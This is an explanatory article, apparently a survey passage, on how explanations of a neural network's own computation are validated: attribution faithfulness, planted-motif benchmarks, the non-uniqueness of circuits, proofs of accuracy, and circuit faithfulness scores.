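# Ground Truth in Neural Network Interpretability: How Explanations of a Model's Own Computation Are Validated

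## Explaining a network and explaining the world

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers choose the form of the function and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights until the function fits a set of examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that engineers decide how a model learns but do not decide what it ends up learning. Interpretability is research into what a trained network computes and why it gives the outputs it does. Researchers produce explanations, such as a heat map over an image or a description of an algorithm, and any of these can be wrong. To check an explanation, they need a ground truth, which is a correct answer to score it against, and that answer has to be about the network.

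Suppose a network is trained to estimate the probability of pneumonia from chest X-rays taken at two hospitals. One treats many severe cases, and its technicians put a small metal letter in the corner of each film. The other mostly screens healthy people and uses a different letter. The network can get much of its accuracy from the letter alone. A doctor asks for an attribution map, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the output, and the bright region is the corner with the letter.

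This map is correct as an account of the network, although it is absurd as an account of pneumonia. Editing the image confirms this, since painting over the letter lowers the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.3, while painting over the cloudy patch in the lung leaves it near 0.9. A different method might outline the cloudy patch. Most radiologists would prefer that map, but it would be false as an account of the network, and the hospital might trust the classifier because of it.

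The letter and the numbers here are invented, but doctors have reason to ask whether such classifiers generalize from one hospital to another. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions.

### True to the data, true to the model

The two readings of the X-ray map correspond to two notions of ground truth, which Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) separate in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. One concerns the process that generated the data: which features are really responsible for the label. The other concerns the model: which features move its output, even if it relies on a spurious correlation. They adopt the notion that concerns the model, and they measure it by removal. If $f$ is the network,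 $x$ the input and $S_j$ some part of the input, then the importance of that part is

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

the output with the part present minus the output without it. For the metal letter that gives 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows how a small technical choice can switch an explanation between describing the network and describing the world, a change that is easy to miss. The paper examines the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that many attribution methods use. To compute it, one reveals the features of an input one at a time, records how much each revelation changes the model's expected output, and averages over all possible orders. The choice is what to assume about the features still hidden. The *observational* version fills them in with values that are typical given the features already revealed.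 The *interventional* version fills them in without regard to the revealed features, which breaks any correlation between the hidden and revealed ones.

A model with two features shows the difference. Suppose the output equals the first feature, $f(x) = x_1$, so the model ignores $x_2$. Suppose also that both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that both equal 1 for the person in question. In the observational version, revealing $x_2$ first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, because $x_1$ tends to be high when $x_2$ is. Revealing it after $x_1$ changes nothing. The average of the two effects is 0.4, so $x_2$ gets 40% of the credit even though the model ignores it, while the interventional version gives it none.

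Chen and colleagues found the same thing in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. Body mass index still had nonzero observational values because it correlates with features the model uses. They don't consider this simply a mistake, since it can help an auditor notice that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute its builders excluded.

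Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the question, and they support this with two experiments. In the first, a loan applicant wants to know what to change to get a loan from a particular bank's model. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average in that order. The predicted odds of default fell far more under the interventional ranking. The second experiment used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Here the observational ranking recovered more of the 40, because it spread credit to relevant genes that the fitted model didn't use. An explanation can thus score better at describing the world by being less accurate about the model. Chen and colleagues add that being true to the model is the better choice for most uses of explainable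 AI.

The interventional version also has a drawback, because it evaluates the model on inputs that could never occur, such as a person with a huge waist and a tiny weight. A painted-over X-ray is a mild case of this, so some of the drop from 0.9 to 0.3 could be due to the paint itself.

### Planting the cause does not settle what the network uses

One way to get ground truth is to generate data with a known cause planted in it and check whether the explanation finds that cause. Researchers tried this early with graph neural networks, which take in nodes and the edges between them (atoms and bonds, say) and repeatedly update each node's numbers from those of its neighbours. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), the developers of GNNExplainer, the first explanation method made for these networks, generated random graphs and attached small motifs to them,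 such as a house shape. The motif determined the label, so an explainer did well if it pointed to the motif.

The motif correctly explains the label in the data, but a trained network may reach the label another way. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) made this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. Chaszczewicz lists the pitfalls they described. A network may output one class by default and detect only evidence for the other. Part of a motif may be enough to determine the label, so the network doesn't need the rest. A trivial rule such as "highlight the nearest neighbours" may score well even though it is unrelated to what the network does. And a badly trained network may not use any sensible evidence, in which case the explainer scores poorly because of the network's failure.

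*DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022), which Faber and Wattenhofer co-wrote, describes a graph network whose every step converts into a small decision tree that a person can read. On a standard benchmark where each graph contains either a house or a cycle, the network reached 100% accuracy by classifying a graph as a house if at least five nodes were in the "house" state, and as a cycle otherwise. It had no representation of a cycle for an explainer to find, although the benchmark's answer key requires explanations to identify one. In another benchmark, the network has to pick out the nodes of a cycle attached to a binary tree. It classified the nodes at the second layer, before information from the whole cycle could have reached any of them. Apart from the root, only cycle nodes in those graphs have exactly two neighbours, and the network picked out nodes that were next to a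 node with two neighbours.

The assumed ground truth can also be wrong for real data. For MUTAG, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, several earlier papers took a particular nitrogen-oxygen group as the correct explanation. Müller and colleagues point out that every molecule in MUTAG has that group, so its presence cannot distinguish the classes. The molecules can be classified with 89% accuracy by counting how many bonds each atom has.

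Their readable network is an unusual design, and an ordinary graph network might solve the same tasks differently. But in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) also found that ordinary graph networks predicted correctly in nearly all cases from either the square or the triangle inside the planted house, just as they did from the full house.

An explanation can also match the planted answer while misdescribing the network. Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, trained a deliberately biased network on graphs in which the type of background graph correlated with the type of motif. A good explanation should have exposed the bias, but PGExplainer, a widely used method, still pointed to the motif, much as it had for an unbiased network. It would have passed a test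 that compared its explanations with the planted motif.

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) states the general rule that it is incorrect to score explanations against a planted explanation the network does not rely on. To address this problem, Faber and colleagues designed three new benchmarks that rule out the known alternative ways to solve the task. Chaszczewicz reports that no explainer mastered all three. These benchmarks are an improvement because they make the network more likely to use the intended solution, but the training procedure still determines what it learns.

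### Plausible and faithful explanations

For language models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes a related distinction that much of the later literature has adopted. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output. The outline around the cloudy lung is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it.

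They therefore advise against having people grade explanations for faithfulness, because someone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also advise against judging explanations by human-written correct answers, since these record what a model ought to rely on rather than what it does rely on, and a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does.

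Even an explanation's usefulness is poor evidence that it reflects the model's computation. In one thought experiment, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although no highlight showed how the model reached its answer.

Their advice to test explanations also covers models designed to supply their own. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) give a good reason for this in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, which shows that self-explaining graph networks can output explanations that have nothing to do with how the networks infer labels.

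Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions, which they describe but do not defend. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model treats similar inputs similarly if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. This third assumption is the justification for testing an explanation by erasing the words it highlights and checking whether the output changes.

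The X-ray case casts doubt on the first of these. If the letter and the disease always occur together in the test images, a network that uses the letter and a network that uses the lungs will make the same predictions on all of them. Only new images with the letter removed or swapped would distinguish the two networks.

Jacovi and Goldberg call a perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and argue for assessing degrees of faithfulness instead, but six years later there is still no agreed scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about this problem, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because different tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model.

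### Full access and no answer key

Researchers who have a network's weights can record every intermediate number, change any of them, and rerun the network on the same input as often as they like. Neuroscientists have nothing close to this access to a brain. *Zorro* (2021), a paper on explaining graph networks, understates how much researchers can see when it compares collecting a true explanation to asking the trained model what it was thinking.

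The list of every multiplication and addition a network performs is, in one sense, a complete and exact explanation of its computation, but it runs to billions of steps and is useless to a person. People want a shorter, higher-level description, such as "it detects the letter and adds a fixed amount to the score". Any such description leaves things out, and the weights do not show which omissions are acceptable or whether only one good description exists. More access to the network does not solve this problem, because there would still be no standard for judging whether a summary is correct.

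How hard it is to supply that standard depends on what the explanation asserts, and there are three levels of claim to keep apart.

- A claim about *inputs* is that certain parts of the input matter. In the X-ray case: the corner letter raises the output.
- A claim about *components* is that certain parts of the network matter, for instance that a particular group of units in a middle layer carries the information about the letter.
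- A claim about the *algorithm* is a claim about what the network does with that information. Perhaps it tells the two letters apart and adds a fixed amount for the busier hospital. Perhaps it responds to anything bright in that corner.

Two algorithms can rely on the same parts of the input but compute different things. The letter-recogniser and the brightness-detector could produce the same attribution map on every film from the busier hospital, and differ only when someone places a blank piece of metal in the corner. Müller and colleagues similarly separate *what* a network uses from *how* it uses it. On a set of proteins, their readable network counted the nodes that belonged to certain chemical structures and classified the protein as an enzyme if the count was low enough. It ignored how the parts were connected. A heat map could mark the nodes it counted, but could not show that it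 was counting them. Evidence about what a network uses should therefore not be treated as evidence about how it uses it.

### Terms for the inside of a network

Most recent work on components and algorithms concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. An *activation* is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes in turning an input into an output. Unlike weights, activations change from one input to the next.

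The running list at each position is the *residual stream*. Each layer takes it as input and adds something to it, in the standard design first from attention heads and then from an MLP:

$$x' = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \text{MLP}(x').$$

An *attention head* moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give to each position in the text (in most language models, only to that position and earlier ones) and adds in a transformed mixture of their contents. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's list of numbers by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix. A *circuit* is a subset of these components and the connections between them that a researcher claims carries out a particular task.

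A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers think the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. "This text is in French" could be one. Researchers who already have a property in mind can train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to predict the property from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may never use it. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from presence alone.

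A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) starts without a list of properties. It is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant and most of the coefficients $f_i$ are zero for any one input. The hope is that each direction $d_i$ corresponds to one feature. People, or other models, then have to work out what each direction stands for.

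To test whether a component matters, researchers use *ablation*, which means replacing the component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, and checking how the output changes. An *interchange intervention* is an ablation that inserts the same component's activation from another input. Some authors call it resample ablation or activation patching. For example, researchers can run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", then copy one attention head's activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that head carried information that determines the city.

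### Independent ground truth

A ground truth is *independent* if someone can determine the correct answer without using the method under test or the kind of measurement that method optimises. For example, suppose a method searches for the components whose removal damages the output most. A score that measures this damage will favour that method whether or not its results describe the computation well.

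Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use a removal formula to calculate ground truth about the network itself, and their synthetic data let them remove parts of an input without leaving artefacts. But they acknowledge that many attribution methods estimate importance by the same calculation. For those methods, comparison with the ground truth tests how well they carry out the calculation, on the assumption that it measures importance.

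An answer key that scores each motif by how much the output changes when the motif is removed can miss what the network responds to. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a graph contains motif A or motif B, and 0 otherwise. If a graph contains both, removing A leaves the output at 1, so A scores 1 − 1 = 0, and B scores 0 for the same reason. The key gives neither motif any importance, although the network responds to nothing else. According to Chaszczewicz, Faber and colleagues raised this case as an objection to evaluation by removal. An attribution method that used the same formula would make the same mistake and match the key perfectly.

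Planted motifs have a different weakness, because the answer key they provide describes the data rather than the network's computation. The key is independent of the explanation method, since the researchers who planted the motifs already know where they are.

Researchers can get an answer key that is both independent and about the network by writing the network by hand. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 graph networks so that each detects one chemical motif, much as other researchers compile transformers from written programs. They tested each network on more than five million molecules without its motif, as well as on molecules that contain it, and found no errors. The answer key still involves some judgement. For example, when a motif has a wildcard that any neighbouring atom can fill, they decided that the neighbour belongs to the correct explanation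 because its presence affects the result. They based that decision on the rule they had built into the network, without using an explainer.

The results would have been hard to get any other way. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer mostly did no better than chance. The strongest method was Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each input feature along a path from a blank input to the real one. Its success depended on how the network's final step was written. Matuszek and colleagues wrote one version that takes a maximum over atoms and another that computes a smooth "or", and both classified the test molecules perfectly. Integrated Gradients ranked the motif's atoms perfectly for most of the 14 motifs with the smooth version, but for only one with the maximum.

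If the network had been trained, nobody could have said whether the explainer or the network was at fault. But these networks are small and untrained, and Matuszek and colleagues do not claim that the same failures occur in other architectures. Ground truth for interpretability has to be independent and also informative about the networks that people want to understand.

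## Whether a network has one correct explanation

Matuszek and colleagues could score explainers against a correct answer because they wrote the rule into each network themselves. To score explanations of a trained network the same way, researchers have to assume that it contains one rule to find, even though nobody wrote one into it. They disagree about whether that assumption is true.

### The realist view

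In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take the realist view that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to recover the algorithm a network has learned, extract an explanation that is already there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that does well on new data must have picked up regularities from its training data, and that its internal structure embodies them. They call the ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of that structure its *ur-explanation*.

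This lets them separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Suppose a network multiplies whole numbers correctly. "It adds repeatedly" and "it looks the product up in a table" are both behaviourally faithful explanations, but a realist holds that there is a fact about which method the network uses.

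Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for a single ur-explanation using the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from true. They first apply it to the network itself, arguing that a network that predicts new data well probably contains something close to a true theory of its task. They then apply it to a researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm that the network uses them as the explanation claims, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were wrong. They add that the statistical tests researchers run are probably much too weak to justify that conclusion.

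The argument is a reason to doubt that a wrong explanation would pass such tests by luck, but not a reason to think that only one explanation can pass them.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a network has one correct explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call an explanation *identifiable*, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that fits the available evidence. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, so it makes sense to ask which gates the network uses and where they are.

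Researchers usually look for a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that agreed with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

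Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. The usual test is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of matched interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR on the same network. Both reached a perfect score, and there were 159 different ways to place them among the neurons. In another XOR network, they tried all 56 formulas up to a certain depth, and four aligned perfectly, each in two or four different places.

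These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit in that second network, and some differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of inputs that never occurs. But others differ in substance. In one interpretation, a neuron in the second hidden layer detects that the inputs are equal, and the output neuron negates it. In another, the neuron next to it detects that the inputs differ, and the output neuron copies it. Both interpretations describe the same weights. The neighbouring neuron has three levels of activation: the lowest when both inputs are 1, a middle one when both are 0, and the highest when they differ. If a researcher sets the threshold between "off" and "on" below the middle level, the neuron computes "not both". If the threshold is above the middle level, the neuron computes XOR by itself.

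As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

All of this concerns toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be different. They trained one larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or steer a network might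 be content with any explanation that works.

The counts are awkward for a realist because the rival explanations match the activations neuron by neuron. A realist might still hope that another criterion, such as simplicity, would identify the right one.

### Two sufficient pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which choosing the simplest explanation cannot settle which one is correct. (The title refers to a brain-scan study whose standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish.) The example resembles the graph network that responds to motif A or motif B, but here the redundancy is inside the network.

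Let the input $X$ be 0 or 1, and let $p$ be the probability that it is 1. Two internal nodes copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B.$$

The network thus computes $Y = X$, and either node alone would be enough. The four candidate circuits are the empty one, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. Scoring a circuit means setting every node outside it to 0 and comparing its output with the network's.

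The circuit {A} sets node B to 0, so $Y = A = X$ and the output is always right. The circuit {B} sets node A to 0, so $Y = B = X$ and the output is again always right. The circuit {A, B} removes nothing, so it is always right too. Only the empty circuit makes errors. It always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever $X = 1$, so its error is $p$.

Three circuits, {A}, {B} and {A, B}, therefore have a perfect score. Choosing the smallest eliminates {A, B}, the only one that includes both pathways, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no other preference can break the tie unless it favours one of the nodes by name.

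To separate the candidates, one has to force a node to a chosen value and ask each circuit to predict the result. A circuit ignores any intervention on a node outside it, because that node is fixed at 0. Suppose we force A to 1. The network now outputs 1 whatever the input is. The circuit {B} still predicts $Y = X$, which is wrong when $X = 0$, so its error is $1 - p$. Working out the other cases in the same way gives these error rates:

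| Circuit | Nothing forced | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 | A forced to 0 | B forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | $p$ | 1 | 1 | $p$ | $p$ |
| {A} | 0 | 0 | $1-p$ | $p$ | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | $1-p$ | 0 | 0 | $p$ |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only {A, B} is right in every column. Forcing A to 1 is the same as copying A's activation from a run where the input was 1, so these are ordinary interchange interventions. They work better than simple ablation here because they can put a node in a state that the current input would not produce.

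The solution depends on knowing where the two pathways are. In a large network, the redundant pathways may be active on only some inputs, and finding the interventions that separate them is an open problem. The solution also selects the whole network as the correct circuit. A circuit that must predict the effect of every possible intervention exactly cannot leave out any component that makes a difference, so it no longer summarizes the network.

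### Explanations as answers to chosen questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a general framework, in which an explanation is a *surrogate*: a simpler model that stands in for the network and answers questions about it. To define an interpretability task, a researcher has to make three choices:

- a *query distribution* $\mu$, which fixes the questions the surrogate has to answer and how much each one counts;
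- a *class of admissible explanations* $\mathcal{E}$, such as circuits or linear probes;
- a *discrepancy measure* $D$, which scores how far the surrogate's answer is from the truth.

If $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer to a question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ gives, then the explanation's expected error is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[ D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q)\big) \right].$$

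The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher agreed in advance to ignore. In the two-pathway example, $\mathcal{E}$ contains four circuits. If $\mu$ only asks for the output, three of them tie for the lowest error. Adding the questions about forced nodes leaves one. When some candidate answers every question correctly, adding questions can rule out other perfect candidates but cannot create new ones.

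Familiar methods fit this scheme. For probes, the questions are about activations the network produces without intervention, and the admissible explanations are usually linear maps. For circuit scores, the questions are about what happens when everything outside the circuit is ablated. For IIA, they are about interchange interventions.

The framework also separates two reasons why explanations fail to be unique. *Underspecification* occurs when there is too little evidence to decide among the explanations allowed. It mainly affects probes, attribution maps and sparse autoencoders, which look for patterns that fit, and the remedy is to allow fewer explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a theorem that almost any algorithm can be aligned with a network if every possible mapping is allowed. *Overdetermination* occurs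 when the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient, like A and B. It mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery, and the remedy is to ask more questions.

Overdetermination remains a problem even when measurements are exact. The effect of ablating one attention head is a well-defined number, and two careful researchers will agree on it. They cannot conclude from that number alone that the head is *where* the model does the task, because another head may do the same job.

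When several explanations tie, the framework requires a researcher to report all of them, with their uncertainty, and to compare the finding with what the same method returns on randomised networks. Once the task is fixed, the best explanation is an objective matter. But the framework doesn't fix the task, so a researcher could choose one for which their preferred explanation comes out best. The safeguard is disclosure, which at least lets readers see that the choice was an assumption.

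This is compatible with realism. A network might have one true algorithm, but anyone who claims to have found it still needs evidence that rules out competing explanations.

### Differences in level of description

Some explanations that seem to compete may be compatible. "It sorts the list" and "it keeps swapping neighbours that are out of order" can both be true of the same program. Sun and Toneva argue that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of abstraction, so a network must have several. They count two interpretations as equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other.

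This definition makes it possible to test whether two networks share an algorithm without specifying the algorithm. The test first makes an altered copy of each network by changing components that play no part in the task. It then checks whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its own copy or to those of the second network, where "closer" means that a linear map can convert one set into the other with less error. It repeats the comparison from the second network's side and averages the results over many altered copies. If the two networks share an algorithm, both outcomes should be about equally likely, which gives a score near 1. If each network is always closer to its own copy, the score is 0.

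Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known answers, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 transformers for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflected how similar two algorithms were, as well as whether they were the same.

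Sun and Toneva also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. But some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and they could not explain why. The agreement is also weaker evidence than the result on the handwritten algorithms, because they already knew from the earlier circuits what result to expect and which components they could safely alter.

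This only partly answers Méloux and colleagues, because their competing explanations of XOR all described the network at the same level, as logic gates attached to neurons. A difference in level therefore cannot reconcile an account in which the output negates one neuron with an account in which it copies another.

### Many circuits, one mechanism

Circuits may also differ when the computation is the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task, the model sees a series of unrelated words, then the first few again, and has to produce the word that came next the first time. Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They used four frequency bands and a control condition with words sampled by frequency, and drew three datasets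 for each. For each model and dataset, they ran ACDC, a standard circuit-finding algorithm that goes through the connections one by one and removes those that barely affect the output. This gave 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialised when compared by their connections. In all five models, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two circuits from different bands. In the largest model, an average of only 27% of a circuit's connections appeared in all five conditions. From these results alone, a researcher might conclude that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

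Makou and colleagues then took the connections shared by all conditions, added those found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. If the added connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly with their own band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random connections raised it by 0.010. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the connections' own band. The small advantage on their own band was statistically significant when the researchers ablated with activations from another input, but not when they used average activations.

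In every model except the smallest, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the fully shared core and the full circuit. Much of the variety came from chance. When Makou and colleagues ran the algorithm three times on different samples from the same band, only 21% to 27% of the largest model's connections appeared in all three runs. Yet circuits worked about as well on one another's data as on their own.

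A negative result like this could mean that the tests are not sensitive enough. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and in those six the same tests found a difference in function. The results of a smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models broadly agreed with those from the copying task.

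The way a circuit is scored can hide whether a network has one correct explanation. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections the algorithm rejected. When Makou and colleagues scored the fully shared core this way, its measured accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the selected connections.

So a list of components can be far from unique while the algorithm stays the same. This supports realism, but how strongly depends on what the tests can detect. Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between bands at the position where the model makes its prediction, and in all but the smallest model the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time. This shows that the bands store the answer in an interchangeable form, but two different procedures could still produce that form. The attention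 heads provide better evidence about the procedure. Heads with the pattern known from earlier work on copying were concentrated in the shared core, which contained all 25 of them in the largest model. Makou and colleagues did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

### What a proof of accuracy certifies

Experiments sample a network's behaviour, whereas a proof can cover all of it, so one might hope that proofs could settle which explanation is right. But some proofs are available for any network without analysing how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a record of each step in a network's computation on one input is a formal proof of its output for that input. Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy. For lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, that takes $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, runs.

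In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to find shorter proofs of their accuracy. They trained the transformers to output the largest number in a list. An explanation of such a model might be that its attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. To turn this into a proof, a program reads the weights and calculates how strongly the head favours larger numbers. The program then assumes that everything the explanation leaves out counts against the right answer as much as possible, and it marks an input as correct only if the right answer still scores highest. This gives a minimum accuracy that is guaranteed even if the explanation is poor, though a poor explanation makes the minimum lower or the calculation longer.

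This makes a proof a demanding test of an explanation, because anything the explanation omits weakens the bound that can be proved. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that many small worst-case errors add up. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to small networks trained to combine permutations. Its explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, with about a third of the computation needed to check every input. Earlier explanations of such networks gave no useful guarantee, so attempting a proof can show that an explanation is incomplete.

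The theorem, however, only gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The mechanism appears only in the proof, and the two-pathway network shows how little a proof may establish about it. Consider a proof that uses node A and assumes nothing about B. When $X = 1$, A is 1 and the output is correct whatever B does. When $X = 0$, the output depends on B, so the proof has to assume an error. It therefore guarantees an accuracy of $p$, and a proof that uses only B guarantees the same. Using both nodes raises the guarantee to 100%, so in this case the bound shows that {A} and {B} are each incomplete, which the ordinary circuit score did not. But running the network on its two possible inputs also proves 100% accuracy, without referring to either node.

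We also can't use a tight bound to choose between two correct descriptions of the same weights. In the XOR circuit with 24 interpretations, a proof that the output is correct can use either the fact that one neuron detects equal inputs or the fact that its neighbour is most active when the inputs differ.

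## Faithfulness scores for circuits

Researchers rarely try to prove claims about a circuit in a language model. They usually report a faithfulness score, which measures how much of the network's behaviour remains when only the circuit works normally. The score takes little compute, applies to any network, and measures the network rather than the world. But it isn't an independent ground truth, because most methods of finding circuits optimise for what it measures.

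### How the score works

Most circuit studies follow a common workflow, as Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues observed in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). With the scoring included, the steps are these:

1. Choose a task and write prompts for it. In the Greater-Than task, a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" calls for a number above 17, and GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, supplies one.
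2. Pair each prompt with a contrast input that has the same form but lacks the information the task depends on. Here the start year could end in 01, which rules out almost no ending.
3. Choose a candidate circuit.
4. Run the network on the original prompt, but replace the activations of everything outside the circuit, for instance with the activations from the contrast input.
5. Compare the output with that of the intact network.

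The comparison needs a number. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. A common measure, $m$, is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one, averaged over the prompts. If $N$ is the intact network, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, with everything replaced, then the faithfulness score is

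$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A circuit scores 1 if it performs as well as the full network and 0 if it performs no better than an empty circuit. Scores can also be above 1 or below 0.

An invented example shows how much the fourth step matters. Suppose the intact network has a logit difference of 4.0. A researcher replaces everything outside the circuit with average activations and gets a logit difference of 3.5 for the circuit and 0.5 for the empty circuit. The score is 3.0 / 3.5, or 0.86. A colleague tests the same circuit with activations from contrast inputs and gets 2.6 and 0.2, so the score is 2.4 / 3.8, or 0.63. The first researcher might publish the circuit, while the second might keep looking for missing parts.

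Setting a component's activations to zero is simpler than replacing them with an average or with activations from a contrast input, but zero is an arbitrary value that the component may never output, and later components may depend on its usual average. An average over many prompts removes what varies between them and keeps what they share. An activation from a contrast input also keeps what the original and contrast inputs share, and it is a value the component actually produces.

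Researchers still use scores of this kind. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, combines them across many circuit sizes, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the result for Llama 3.1.

### The indirect-object circuit

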